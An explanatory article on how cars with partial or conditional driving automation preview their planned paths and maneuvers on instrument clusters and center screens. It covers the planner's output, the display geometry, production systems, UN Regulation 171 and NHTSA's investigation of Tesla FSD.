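# Trajectory and maneuver previews on instrument clusters and center screens

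## What is a maneuver preview, and what is it for?

A maneuver preview is any display that shows the driver what a car with automated steering and speed control plans to do in the next few seconds. For example, suppose such a car is approaching a slower truck on a motorway while the driver supervises. On the instrument cluster, the screen behind the steering wheel, the line ahead of the car's icon bends into the left lane and a small arrow lights up next to it. The steering wheel has not moved yet, so the driver has two or three seconds to check the mirror. If a motorcycle is coming up fast on the left, the driver can hold the wheel straight to prevent the lane change.

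The line in this scene shows the planned path, the course the automation is set to drive. If each point on the path also has a time, the path is a trajectory, which specifies where the car will be at a given moment, such as three seconds from now, as well as which way it will go.

### The forms of preview

A path line is a line or ribbon that starts at the car and runs along the planned path. It shows direction well but speed badly, since a line through a bend looks much the same at 50 km/h as at 80. Points marking future positions can show both. If the display puts a dot where the car will be after one, two and three seconds, the dots represent positions 25 meters apart at a steady 25 meters per second (90 km/h). If the car is about to brake at 5 meters per second squared, the gaps, starting from the car, shrink to 22.5, 17.5 and 12.5 meters, so the driver can see the braking before feeling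 it.

Simpler previews identify the maneuver without showing its geometry. A lane-change arrow, or text such as "Changing lanes", shows which lane the car will move to but not how close it will come to a vehicle already there. A braking sign shows that the car will slow down, but usually not how hard. A countdown gives the seconds until the maneuver starts and makes sense only together with one of the other forms. Even the ordinary turn-signal arrow on the dashboard is a crude preview when the automation switches it on before a lane change.

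All of these can appear on a head-down display, which is a screen below the windshield, such as the instrument cluster or the center screen in the middle of the dashboard. They can also appear on a head-up display, an image the driver sees at or through the windshield. A head-up display counts as augmented reality if its graphics line up with the road, so that the path line seems to lie on the asphalt. *Visual displays for automated driving* (Manca, de Winter and Happee, 2015) describes an early example from a driving simulator, in which graphics over the road scene indicated a lane change.

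The same screens often show similar-looking graphics that serve other purposes. Many cars draw the vehicles and lane markings that their sensors have detected. A truck icon on the cluster means that the car has detected a truck, but it doesn't show whether the car will brake behind it or pull out around it. A mode icon, typically a small steering wheel that changes color, shows whether the automation is on. Kim, van Egmond and Happee (2024), in *How manoeuvre information via auditory (spatial and beep) and visual UI*, separated mode from maneuver information in a simulator experiment with a 10-inch tablet on the center console. Their baseline screen had only the mode icon. The other versions added text and images for overtaking, slowing down, turning right and passing a roundabout, and only these additions are maneuver previews.

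### What Level 2 and Level 3 ask of the driver

A preview's importance depends on what the driver is supposed to be doing when it appears. The usual terms for the driver's role come from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard that sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. Cars with previews and a human at the wheel mostly fall into two of these levels.

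Under partial automation (Level 2), the car steers and controls its speed, and the driver must supervise at all times. The standard defines supervising as both watching the system's performance and responding when it does something inappropriate. In the standard's example, a driver notices in a curve that adaptive cruise control is failing to hold its set distance to the car in front, and brakes. *Levels of Automation*, a one-page public chart from NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, tells drivers, "You drive, you monitor."

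Under conditional automation (Level 3), the car drives itself within limits, for instance in heavy traffic on certain motorways. The driver does not have to watch the road but must take over when asked, and must also respond to evident vehicle failures, such as a burst tire that pulls the car to the left. SAE International calls this being "receptive" and distinguishes it from monitoring, just as people can notice a fire alarm without having kept watch on it.

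At Level 2, a preview helps the driver supervise the car, which is already the driver's duty. At Level 3, the driver may be reading when the arrow appears and is not at fault for missing it. Experimenters sometimes still ask participants to supervise a Level 3 car, which is more than the standard requires of a driver.

The preview does not show which automation level is active. *Trustworthy Automated Driving through Increased Predictability* points out that the vehicle performs much the same maneuvers at both levels, while the driver's tasks are quite different. The driver may need to check a lane change on one stretch of road but not on the next, even though the preview shows the same arrow, and has to use the mode display to tell whether a check is needed.

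### From looking to acting

A preview's hardest job is to help drivers catch silent failures, which are automation errors that trigger no warning. Suppose a Level 2 car is travelling at 25 meters per second toward a broken-down van in its lane that the sensors have not detected. No chime sounds, because the software's data show an empty lane. In *Towards Highly Automated Driving*, Flemisch, Nashashibi and colleagues (2010) found that drivers reacted later to sudden events the system had not detected than they did when driving manually.

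The van is 150 meters away. The time to collision, the seconds left before impact if nothing changes, is the gap divided by the closing speed, here 150 / 25 = 6 seconds. In that time the driver must return to manual control, which is called a takeover. The car can request a takeover, as a Level 3 system does when lane markings fade out, or the driver can take over without a request, as must happen here. For the preview to prompt a takeover, the driver has to look at the display, compare it with the road, decide that the plan is wrong and act in time.

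Looking at the preview is harder than it sounds. When a car plans a lane change, the picture changes, and a sound can prompt the driver to look. With the van ahead, the picture stays the same because the car still plans to drive straight on, as it has for the past ten minutes, so there is no change for a sound to signal. On a head-down display, looking also takes the driver's eyes off the road for a moment.

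The comparison then needs information that the screen does not show. An undetected van is also missing from the car's picture of the traffic, so a driver who looks only at the cluster sees a path line running through an empty lane. Only someone who has seen the van through the windshield can notice the error. This requires situation awareness, which means perceiving what is around the car, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. For example, a driver with situation awareness sees hazard lights ahead, understands that the van is standing still and expects that something in this lane will have to brake. A preview can help only with foreseeing, and only for the driver's own car.

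A driver who has seen both the van and the line still has to interpret the line. The automation may have missed the van, or the car may brake later than the driver would and not be displaying the braking yet. If the car normally displays a sign before braking, a missing sign could mean either that the automation has failed or that braking is not due yet. Wrong steering is easier to recognize, because a line that bends toward a concrete barrier is visibly wrong on its own.

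Whether a driver can act in time depends partly on braking distance. At a firm 7 meters per second squared, braking from 25 meters per second to a stop takes 25² / (2 × 7), or about 45 meters. That leaves 105 of the 150 meters, or 4.2 seconds, for the glance, the comparison, the decision and the movement of the foot before braking starts. If the preview covers only the next three seconds of driving, the path line first reaches the van when the van is 75 meters away. After subtracting the braking distance, the driver has 30 meters left, or 1.2 seconds. A driver who waited for the line to reach the van before deciding would very likely brake too late.

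The success rates of the four steps also multiply. If, for illustration, a driver managed each step 90% of the time, given success at the one before, they would complete all four about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). This matters when interpreting experiments. If a study shows people a still picture and asks whether the plan is safe, they don't have to choose when to look, so good answers are little evidence of how often a driver would have glanced at the right moment.

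Without a preview, a driver who is watching the road still sees the van and may brake at once. The preview can help a driver who has seen the van but is waiting for the car to respond. Some drivers do wait, because the car has responded every other time.

### Reassurance and alarm

The first aim of a preview is to reassure people when the car's plan is sound. Previews also help people catch errors, but that may not be their main purpose. Kim and colleagues regard transparency as crucial for trust. By transparency, they mean that users can understand what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next. A car that drifts left without notice is alarming even when the lane change is safe, and an alarmed driver may grab the wheel. This would be an unneeded intervention, which means a takeover or veto when the car's plan was sound. Such an intervention can itself be dangerous, for example if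 the driver swerves back toward a truck halfway through the maneuver.

The second aim is to alarm drivers when the automation's plan is wrong, but the same picture also has to reassure them when the plan is right. In a silent failure, the automation has no data showing that its plan is wrong, so it draws the bad path in the same color and with the same crisp edge as the good ones. The driver has already seen hundreds of good paths, and each gave a little more reason to believe the next without checking it. A driver who has stopped checking will not compare the path with the road, which is how they would notice the error.

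Designers should aim for calibrated trust, which rises and falls with how well the system can handle the situation. A driver with calibrated trust relaxes on a dry, well-marked motorway but sits up with both hands on the wheel where roadworks have made the lane markings confusing. According to Manca and colleagues, over-trust can lead to misuse of the automation, and under-trust to disuse. A preview that raised trust in all conditions could therefore reduce disuse but encourage misuse, so higher trust scores on a questionnaire are not enough to show that a preview is good.

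Manca and colleagues take up a proposal to display how uncertain the automation is. This could help in fog or on worn lane markings, where the software can detect that its data are poor. It would not warn the driver about the van if the sensors returned a clean reading of an empty lane.

### Cockpits first, then cars

Maneuver previews come from aviation and are older than automated cars. The standard cockpit instrument, the flight director, gave pilots steering commands but did not show what came next. A "tunnel in the sky" display drew the route as a corridor in perspective, so a pilot could see a turn coming and prepare for it, much as a driver uses the view of the road ahead. Theunissen and Mulder, in *Pilot-in-the-Loop Studies into Manual Control Strategies with Perspective Flightpath Displays*, trace the discussion of such displays to the early 1950s and list simulator evaluations from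 1968 on. NASA's Langley Research Center has worked on them since the late 1970s, according to *A Description of the "Crow's Foot" Tunnel Concept*.

Grunwald, in *Predictor Symbology in Computer-Generated Pictorial Displays*, a report for NASA, added a second element: an airplane symbol inside a tunnel 300 feet wide. The symbol showed the position the real aircraft would reach some seconds later, so the pilot could compare where the aircraft should go with where it was heading.

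A car's path line appears to descend from the tunnel display used in aircraft, but people use it differently. A pilot flying by hand took the tunnel as correct and checked the flying against it, whereas the driver of an automated car has to check the line against the road. *Avionic Pictorial Tunnel-/Pathway-/Highway-In-The-Sky Workshops* (Parrish, 2003) records that pilots at NASA workshops in the 1990s saw little or no merit in a "Noodle Tunnel" whose near end always stayed attached to their own aircraft, because it gave no cue to how far off course they were. A car's path line has a similar problem because it also starts at the vehicle. The workshops also raised concerns about clutter and about graphics hiding hazards, both of which apply to windshield displays.

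The European HAVEit (Highly Automated Vehicles for Intelligent Transport) was one of the larger early car projects. It ran from January 2008 to July 2011 with 17 partners and seven demonstration vehicles (Schieben, 2012, *The HAVEit project*). According to the EU's research portal CORDIS, one of its aims was to hand the driving back to the human step by step when a situation turned critical, instead of simply switching off. The display followed from that aim. Manca and colleagues describe a scale with the available levels of automation, a monitor with the status of steering and speed control, and a message field for suggestions such as "Stay in lane – Vehicle in left blind spot". That message advises the driver what to do but does not yet preview what the car will do.

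Flemisch and colleagues describe software that produced the information needed for a preview. It weighed eleven possible maneuvers, including lane changes to either side and an emergency stop, and then computed a trajectory for the car to follow. Neither they nor Manca and colleagues describe a path drawn on the screen. Instead, the driver was meant to feel the plan through continuous forces on the steering wheel and accelerator pedal, and through single or double ticks that announced a maneuver.

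## How does a planned path become a picture on the screen?

To show a trajectory like HAVEit's on a screen, a second program must turn a table of numbers into a small drawing many times a second. The drawing leaves out some of the plan, and its line does not always come from the same calculation as the steering.

### What the planner produces

The planner is the part of the driving software that works out where the car should go. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes one from the chip maker NVIDIA, a neural network that takes in camera images and the car's recent motion and produces 64 future positions, one for every tenth of a second. Each position has a distance ahead, a distance to the side and a heading. The last position is 6.4 seconds ahead, a span engineers call the planner's horizon. At 30 meters per second (108 km/h), the car covers 192 meters in that time.

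For each tenth of a second, the network outputs an acceleration and a curvature (how sharply the car turns), and a formula for the motion of a simple vehicle converts them into these positions. NVIDIA's engineers had first trained the network on positions alone, but sensor noise interfered.

A plan is soon out of date, so the planner keeps replacing it. In road tests, NVIDIA's network took 99 milliseconds to produce each plan, or about ten plans a second if it finishes each one before starting the next. Openpilot, a driver-assistance system from comma.ai that owners add to existing cars, runs its driving model 20 times a second, according to the release notes for *openpilot 0.9.9*.

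Planning further ahead takes more computing time. In simulations reported in *Prediction Horizon Requirements for Automated Driving* (2024), a planner averaged more than 10 plans a second, even at its slowest moments, with a horizon of 10 seconds or less. With a 20-second horizon, the rate fell below 10 and the car's acceleration fluctuated enough to make the braking uncomfortable. A preview can't extend beyond the plan, so computing time also limits how far ahead the display can show.

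Some planners also choose a maneuver before they compute any positions. *SafePlanner* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes how Apollo, the open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu, does this. In every cycle, Apollo classifies the situation as one of 14 scenes, such as lane following or an unprotected right turn. It then runs through stages within that scene, such as "stop", "creep" and "cruise", before computing trajectory points. A display could show a text message or a braking sign based on the stage alone, but it needs the points to draw a line.

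### From numbers to a drawing

The display software first selects how much of the plan to draw. It can end the line well before the horizon, and an update can change where the line ends. For example, when Tesla was testing version 10.13 of its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software in 2022, Cristovao reported in *First images of FSD Beta 10.13 surface, revealing improved vehicle path* that the line on the screen now extended much further. Earlier versions might have drawn only a couple of car lengths.

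The software then joins the selected positions with a smooth curve and converts meters into pixels. Sample code from Texas Instruments for reversing-camera guide lines uses a fixed scale of 9 pixels per inch. That works in a parking space, but 90 meters of motorway would need almost 32,000 pixels. A forward preview can fit on the screen by using perspective, as if seen from a camera behind and above the car. *Human-Vehicle Cooperation on Prediction-Level* (Wang, Weisswange and colleagues, 2021) describes a Honda simulator prototype that used such a view, with the planned trajectory shown as an arrow on a 14-inch screen in front of the steering wheel.

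On a flat road with a level camera, a point X meters to the side and Z meters in front of the camera appears fX/Z to the side of the picture's center and fh/Z below the horizon line, where h is the camera's height and f sets the size of the picture. Both distances are divided by Z, so the far part of the planned path looks smaller.

### A lane change in a few millimeters

Suppose the planned path moves the car one lane (3.5 meters) to the left in 5 seconds. A common smooth curve is y = 3.5(10s³ − 15s⁴ + 6s⁵), where y is the sideways shift in meters and s is the elapsed time in seconds divided by 5. The car drives at 30 meters per second. The virtual camera is 8 meters behind the car and 4 meters up, and f is 100 millimeters, so the lane is about 44 millimeters wide on the screen at the car's icon.

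| Time ahead | Distance ahead | Shift on the road | Below the horizon on the screen | Shift on the screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | 0 m | 50 mm | 0 mm |
| 1 s | 30 m | 0.20 m | 10.5 mm | 0.5 mm |
| 2 s | 60 m | 1.11 m | 5.9 mm | 1.6 mm |
| 3 s | 90 m | 2.39 m | 4.1 mm | 2.4 mm |

The first second of the planned path takes up about 40 millimeters of the picture and looks straight. Nearly all of the bend is in the next 6 millimeters, close to the horizon. A driver who glances down could see the tip of the line lean left and cross the lane marking, but could hardly judge how much room the path leaves for a car in the next lane.

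The line also makes the crossing look later than it is. It traces the path of the car's center, which reaches the marking after 2.5 seconds, but the left side of a car 1.8 meters wide reaches it after about 1.8 seconds. A ribbon as wide as the car would show the earlier crossing, at least on a bigger screen.

A shorter line doesn't show the maneuver. A line two car lengths long covers about 10 meters, which the car drives in a third of a second while moving only 1 centimeter to the side. Even a line three seconds long stays straight until less than three seconds before the lane change starts. Honda's prototype switches on the turn signal 3 seconds before the car starts to move over, and the car's icon flashes with it, so the driver gets the signal before such a line starts to bend. This is a good reason to add a symbol to the line. Tesla has done so by filling in the lane in blue during a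 lane change, according to *All Tesla FSD Visualizations and What They Mean* (Cristovao, 2022).

### Why braking is harder to draw

If the same car stays in its lane and brakes at 5 meters per second squared, hard enough to alarm a passenger, it will be 27.5, 50 and 67.5 meters ahead after one, two and three seconds, instead of 30, 60 and 90. Dots marking these positions on the display would sit 0.7, 1.0 and 1.2 millimeters lower than at constant speed. Perspective already crowds the dots together toward the horizon at constant speed, so the driver would have to notice that they are slightly closer together than usual. In a lane change the driver can at least compare the line with the lane marking, but the scene has no similar reference for speed.

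Designers therefore use codes for changes in speed. In Cristovao's guide, a Tesla's path line is dark blue up to the point where the car stops accelerating, and a faded blue section means the car is coming to a stop. Before version 10.8, teal and gray dots showed the same information, so drivers had to learn a new code after the update. Tesla release notes collected by the news site Not a Tesla App describe another code, in which chevrons along the path change in opacity and speed with the strength of the slowdown, and a solid line marks where the car will stop.

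The planner has the data for all this, since a network like NVIDIA's outputs an acceleration for every tenth of a second. But a color doesn't match anything the driver can see on the road. A driver can compare a bend in the line with a bend in the lane, but has to remember what faded blue means and then guess whether it shows enough braking.

A stop marker is easier to check because it shows a specific place, and it works best in town. With the camera from the lane-change example, a marker 10 meters ahead sits about 2 millimeters lower on the screen than one 12 meters ahead. If the scene includes a crosswalk, the driver can see which side of it the car plans to stop on. At 90 meters, a difference of 10 meters moves the marker by only 0.4 millimeters.

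### Should the picture of a curve depend on speed?

A curve that feels gentle at 90 km/h can feel sharp at 130, so a display could bend its line to match how sharp the curve will feel rather than the shape of the road. Rittger, Wiedemann and colleagues compared the two approaches on German roads in *HMI for anticipation of upcoming curvature in automated lateral control*. They used a Wizard-of-Oz setup, in which participants believe the car is driving itself but a person is driving it. The car was a right-hand-drive Opel, so participants could sit on the left, where German drivers sit. They wore a hat with a side cover that hid the real driver's hands.

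The first sample of 24 people had no display. A gong announced each of 29 curves, and participants pressed a button if they would have wanted to check what the car had detected, then rated how strong a curve they would expect a display to show. In most curves the majority pressed the button, though the researchers suspect that the gong may have prompted people to respond. The ratings rose with the sideways acceleration in the curve (a correlation of 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match). This seemed to favor a display adjusted for speed, but the ratings could just as well have followed the curve's shape, because each curve had one fixed speed and tighter curves tended to have higher acceleration.

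Another 24 people then rode with a 7-inch head-down display. It showed two lines running toward the horizon, which could bend to either side in 13 steps. They traveled a stretch of motorway with 15 curves six times, at two speeds. On the first two runs, they set the bend with a slider. They chose stronger bends for tighter curves, and speed made no measurable difference.

On the other four runs, the display moved by itself. The "geometry" version followed the curve's radius, while the "acceleration" version also took the car's speed into account. In a curve with a 776-meter radius, for example, the geometry version went to step 9 at both 130 and 90 km/h, while the acceleration version went to step 4 at 130 km/h and step 2 at 90 km/h. Most participants preferred the geometry version. They rated it more useful, but not significantly more satisfying. The difference in how well the two versions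 suited the road was clearest at the lower speed and in wide curves.

Part of this may come from the scaling. The researchers tied step 13 to the highest acceleration on the route, which occurred on tight ramps, so the acceleration version drew ordinary motorway curves as almost straight. They acknowledge that a different scale might have worked better. Scaling is a less likely explanation for the slider result, since the participants had no version to react to and still ignored speed. That result suggests that people expect the line to look like the road they see, and that braking or speed should have a separate sign next to the line.

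The display was also never wrong. GPS positions triggered prepared animations, and the researchers did not stage any failures, so the study does not show whether drivers would notice if the screen showed a straight line before a sharp curve.

### Is the line the plan?

In Honda's prototype, one module computes the trajectory that goes to both the controls and the screen, so the arrow is a simplified version of the plan. The car will still not follow the plan exactly. NVIDIA's engineers note that the controllers between planner and wheels typically smooth the trajectory further, and openpilot has to learn how long each car's steering takes to respond. These deviations hardly matter on the screen, because 10 centimeters at a distance of 90 meters appears as a tenth of a millimeter.

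Other lines look the same but come from different data. Reversing guide lines are based on the current angle of the steering wheel. A forward line made this way would point straight ahead until the wheel turned, so it would not show a lane change in advance. Rittger and colleagues suggest that camera and map data might be enough to drive a curvature display, in which case it shows the road that the car has detected. Such a display could show a curve correctly even if the car planned to cut across it.

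It matters whether the screen draws the planner's own output or a line that only follows the detected lane, because planners make mistakes even when the rest of the system works. Kim and colleagues ran 20,635 simulated test cases on Apollo's planner and found 520 hazardous behaviors (collisions, cars that got stuck and failures to complete the route), which they traced to 15 causes. If the planner produces a bad path toward another car, the driver can at least see it when the screen draws the planner's output, whereas a line that follows the lane would look normal.

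### Smoothing and delay

A planner that replans from scratch ten or twenty times a second rarely produces the same path twice, so a line drawn directly from its output could jitter. The display software can steady the line by averaging recent plans, but this blurs real changes. For example, the software might average over half a second when the planner switches from staying in the lane to the lane change described above. A quarter of a second after the switch, half of the averaged plans still keep the car in its lane. The point three seconds ahead appears 1.2 meters to the side instead of 2.4, short of the lane marking, and the driver sees a slight drift within the lane. If the planner switches from passing an obstacle on the left to passing it on the right, the averaged path can run straight through the obstacle.

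Averaging over half a second also delays the picture by about a quarter of a second, on top of the tenth of a second that the planner needs. At 30 meters per second, the car travels about 10 meters during the total delay. That delay would use up more than a quarter of the 1.2 seconds that the driver had left to react to the broken-down van.

A better approach is to smooth small differences and show large ones immediately. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a suitable test, although it uses the test to find faults in planners. One of the planners, FrenetiX, recomputes its trajectory in every control cycle, even when nothing requires it. To tell a real change of plan from a routine update, the testing tool adds up the distances between the points of the old and new trajectories and compares the sum with a threshold. In the lane-change example, the three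 points at one, two and three seconds move by a total of 3.7 meters. If each had moved by only 5 centimeters, the sum would be 0.15 meters.

### One network from camera to steering

In a modular system like Apollo, the planning component sends its trajectory to the control component as a message, and the display software only has to read that message to draw the path. A neural network that turns camera images directly into steering commands does not need such a message, so the display has to get the path from another source.

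NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1 network outputs acceleration and curvature commands for the next 6.4 seconds. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes how a final step with no learned parts converts these commands into a path for visualization and evaluation. A line drawn from this path matches the commands because the path is calculated directly from them.

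The network starts from a random sequence of actions and refines it in ten rounds, so two runs on the same images can give different paths. The display has to draw the one the car will use. It also cannot easily show the driver how good that path is, because the released version 1.5 can produce several trajectories but, according to *Beyond Waypoint Regression* (2026), provides no score for ranking them.

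The same network also writes out its reasoning in words, which could be shown as a text preview, but the words and the path can disagree. NVIDIA reports that extra training improved the consistency between them by 37%, so it was far from perfect before. A message such as "slowing for the cyclist" would therefore be weaker evidence of what the car is about to do than the line drawn next to it.

*Learning to Drive from a World Model* (Goff, Hogan and colleagues, 2025) describes an openpilot network with separate outputs for the trajectory, which reaches up to 10 seconds ahead, and the next action, a desired curvature and acceleration. Both come from the same camera images, so they should usually agree, but the paper describes nothing that would force them to.

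openpilot has changed which path it draws on the screen. Its network used to predict the path that a human would drive, and a separate program worked out how to get the car onto it. The screen first showed the network's path and later showed the program's result, which was closer to what the car would attempt. With *openpilot 0.10* (2025), comma.ai removed that program, and the network's path now starts at the car's current position. The company does not specify in the release notes for that version or for *openpilot 0.11* which output the screen has drawn since.

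The scene drawn around the planned path is less closely tied to the driving than the path itself. Openpilot's network also outputs lane lines and road edges, but Goff and colleagues state that these are used only for visualization, not steering. A driver therefore can't judge the steering by whether the drawn lane matches the real one. The lane may look crooked on the screen, for example, while the car steers well.

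Tesla has published less about its line. At a computer-vision conference in October 2025, its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, presented a single network that turns camera images and other data into steering and acceleration commands, according to the technology site KOCPC. In its *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* instructions, Tesla tells drivers that a blue line represents their driving path. That description would fit either a line computed from the commands or one that the network produces separately for the screen.

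## What do cars on sale announce, and what do regulators ask for?

An arrow pointing left can mean that the car will change lanes once the driver confirms, or that it will change lanes unless the driver objects. In the first case, a driver who misses the arrow merely stays behind a slow truck. In the second, the car moves into the next lane a few seconds later, without the driver having checked the mirror. Carmakers sell both kinds of system, and regulators treat them differently.

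### Who decides on the lane change?

In the version of BlueCruise that Ford introduced in 2022, the driver starts a lane change by tapping the turn-signal stalk, so the display has little to announce. Nissan's ProPILOT 2.0, launched in Japan in 2019, uses a picture and a sound to propose overtaking, and the driver agrees by putting both hands on the wheel and pressing a switch. BMW's 2023 5 Series also proposes lane changes, but the driver confirms by looking at the door mirror, and a camera detects the glance.

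GM's Super Cruise gained automatic lane changes with the 2022 models. A text message informs the driver, who can cancel the lane change but does not have to confirm it. When Tesla released Navigate on Autopilot in 2018, drivers had to confirm its lane changes. From 2019, they could turn confirmation off and choose a chime or a steering wheel vibration as notice. Tesla's newer FSD (Supervised) changes lanes without confirmation.

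These descriptions cover the systems as they were at launch. Software updates can change a display, as they did with Tesla's colors for braking, so the manual for the installed software version is a better guide to a particular car.

Whether the driver has to confirm a lane change determines what happens when they miss the announcement. Suppose a car announces 20 lane changes on a trip and the driver misses one in ten. If the driver has to confirm each change, the car doesn't make the two they missed, and the trip takes slightly longer. If not, the car makes both changes without anyone having checked them.

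Requiring confirmation doesn't guarantee that the driver checks for traffic either, because pressing a switch can become a habit. BMW's method has an advantage because the glance that confirms the maneuver could also reveal a motorcycle, although the camera can't detect whether the driver noticed it.

### What the UN regulation requires

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), makes the same distinction in law. It sets the conditions under which authorities approve cars with Level 2 automation, which it calls "driver control assistance systems". UNECE's vehicle regulations apply well beyond Europe, and 61 parties apply this one, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

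The original text, in force since 22 September 2024, has these rules on advance notice:

| Who starts the maneuver | What the driver must see beforehand | How early | If the driver does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driver, by a command | No announcement required | Not applicable | No maneuver |
| The car, after the driver confirms | The proposed maneuver, and a specific visual request to confirm it | Early enough to confirm | The car must not start |
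| The car, on its own | The intended maneuver | At least 3 seconds ahead, "where possible" | The car goes ahead |

The manufacturer has to explain the timing of both kinds of announcement to the approval authority. The three-second requirement is less strict than it looks because it applies only "where possible".

The regulation also allows a car to propose a maneuver only if there is a justifiable reason for it and it doesn't cross a lane marking that traffic rules forbid the car to cross. Even after the driver has agreed, the car may start the maneuver only if the target lane is free and the reason still exists. It may not start any maneuver if it detects a risk of collision in its predicted path. If the sensors miss a motorcycle, the driver's own look in the mirror is the only protection.

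The UNECE regulation lets manufacturers choose how a car announces a maneuver. The announcement must be visual, unambiguous and timely, but it can be an arrow, a line or a sentence, and the regulation does not specify which screen must show it. Manufacturers must explain their messages free of charge, in language that non-technical readers understand. The regulation's introduction suggests that a separate standard could one day make displays uniform. Until then, a driver who rents a car of another make has to learn its symbols.

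### Three seconds before what?

The length of the warning depends on when the maneuver begins, and the 2024 text has two relevant definitions. It defines a maneuver in general as a change in trajectory that takes the car at least partly out of its lane, which suggests that the driver would get the notice three seconds before the car starts to move sideways. But a "lane change manoeuvre" starts only when the edge of the front tire crosses the lane marking.

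The turn signal must flash for at least three seconds before the later starting point, when the tire crosses the marking. A shorter time is allowed where national traffic rules permit it and other road users still get enough notice.

In the lane change calculated in the previous section, the side of the car reaches the marking about 1.8 seconds after the car starts to move over. If the turn signal comes on three seconds before the crossing, the car starts moving sideways only about 1.2 seconds later. At 30 meters per second, it covers about 36 meters in those 1.2 seconds.

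If a manufacturer timed the driver's notice in the same way, the driver would have 1.2 seconds to look in the mirror before feeling the car move, and then 1.8 seconds to stop it from leaving the lane. Honda's prototype could also be described as giving "three seconds' notice", but it signals three seconds before the car starts to move over, which would give the driver 4.8 seconds before it leaves the lane.

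The driver must be able to override the system throughout the maneuver by steering against it with no more than 50 newtons of force, about what it takes to hold up a five-liter bottle of water. The regulation also requires that the driver can intervene safely at any time, allowing for reaction time. An authority could use that clause to insist on the longer notice.

### Braking and bends

A maneuver must take the car at least partly out of its lane or direction of travel, so braking in the lane does not count. Under this rule, a manufacturer has to announce a gentle lane change on an empty motorway but not a hard stop behind a queue. Another clause calls for messages that help the driver understand the system's "intended control outputs", which could include braking, but it does not specify how early the messages should come.

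The regulation comes close to requiring a preview for sharp bends. Cars and vans may corner with more than 3 meters per second squared of sideways acceleration only if, among other conditions, the driver gets visual information about the situation. At 25 meters per second, this applies to bends with a radius below about 208 meters (25² / 3). But the situation may be "upcoming or ongoing", so a symbol that lights up in the middle of the bend would also comply.

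A car must also tell the driver when it detects that it is approaching a feature's limits. None of these rules helps when the car does not detect the problem, as with the undetected van.

### Looking at the preview counts as looking away

The regulation requires the car to monitor the driver's eyes or head, and it does not count the dashboard and instrument panel as relevant to driving. A driver who studies a path line on the cluster therefore counts as "visually disengaged", just like one who looks at a phone on the passenger seat.

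A short glance away from the road triggers no warning. Above 10 km/h, the car must prompt the driver to look back at the road after at most five seconds, and more insistently within another three. It may not start a maneuver while such a warning is active. Manufacturers must also address repeated short glances away, which is how a conscientious driver would normally check a head-down preview.

Requiring drivers to watch the road makes sense as a rule against distraction, but it fits badly with the rule on announcements, which lets manufacturers announce a lane change with only a silent picture below the windshield. Most cars tick when the turn signal is on, so the driver usually hears something. Oddly, the regulation is stricter when the car cancels a lane change, requiring a visual signal together with a sound or a vibration.

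### Which version applies now?

The 2024 text mentioned maneuvers started by the car but did not yet have a full set of rules for them. It included the three-second notice, while the paragraph for general requirements contained only the word "Reserved". The next version, the 01 series of amendments, filled this gap. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024), it introduced provisions for maneuvers started by the system and for leaving out requests to put the hands on the wheel. A United Nations notice (2025) made the amendments binding from 26 September 2025.

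Countries then adopted a supplement that removes references to system-initiated maneuvers from the original version, to avoid misinterpretation, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The amended wording therefore applies to a car that overtakes on its own, and the three seconds set in 2024 are best read as the regulators' first idea of reasonable notice.

The amendments also changed how the regulation describes the driver. The earlier 2024 text stated that only the driver is in charge of controlling the vehicle. UNECE's *Proposal for the new 01 series of amendments* (2024) dropped that clause and described the system as carrying out "operational and tactical functions", which include planning maneuvers. According to its introduction, the driver is still responsible, so drivers must answer for maneuvers the system plans and depend on the announcement to learn of them in time.

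GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)* (2026) reports the adoption of a further version, the 02 series, but gives no date for its entry into force. The 01 series became binding six months after its official notification. The same interval would make the 02 series binding around the turn of the year, so the 01 series is probably still the newest version in force in early December 2026.

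The European Transport Safety Council's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) reports that the newest rules allow cars to overtake without the driver's confirmation. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel on motorways but must keep them on it on all other roads, including city streets. The council, a road-safety group, opposes the change. It argues that people become less attentive as systems become more capable, and that a camera can check where drivers are looking but not whether they are paying attention.

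That objection applies directly to previews, because a driver may see the arrow, or at least look toward it, without thinking about the lane change. Requiring confirmation provides a little evidence that the driver has understood the proposal, while only announcing the maneuver provides no such evidence.

Some governments also had doubts. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA* includes the minutes of the UN working party that drafts these rules. In January 2026, Norway's representative welcomed stronger driver monitoring but feared that the new freedoms would bring Level 2 systems too close to cars that drive themselves. China's representative asked whether anyone had evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the task force replied that each version added new uses and was not meant to fix safety deficiencies, which explains why the amendments came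 so quickly but does not answer China's question about evidence.

### China's own standard

China does not apply the UN regulation. At the same January meeting, its representative said China was watching the regulation closely while developing a corresponding national standard. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that in May, when the working party was discussing whether more assistance could be allowed on a "highway-like road", China's expert objected that the concept was incompatible with China's system of road classes.

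The Chinese rules may therefore resemble the UN ones without applying to the same roads. Neither remark was about advance notice, so a Chinese city-driving system may not have to announce a turn three seconds ahead, even if a European one does.

### The US investigation into Tesla

In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator, NHTSA, investigates when it suspects a defect. Its most relevant investigation for previews is PE25012, into Tesla's FSD. The opening document, *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025), estimates that the investigation covers 2.88 million vehicles. It lists 58 incidents, including 14 crashes or fires, and 23 injuries.

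In most of the reports, the car either drives into an intersection against a red light or moves into a lane for oncoming traffic, for example while turning or by crossing a double yellow line. Some drivers complained that FSD gave no warning of what it was about to do, and NHTSA noted that some of the lane changes appeared to leave the driver little notice or opportunity to intervene. The agency said it would assess whether drivers had warning or enough time to respond.

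The complaint that there was "no warning" can mean several things. The screen may have shown a stop at the red light while the car planned to drive on. It may have shown the true plan where the driver wasn't looking, or shown it too late.

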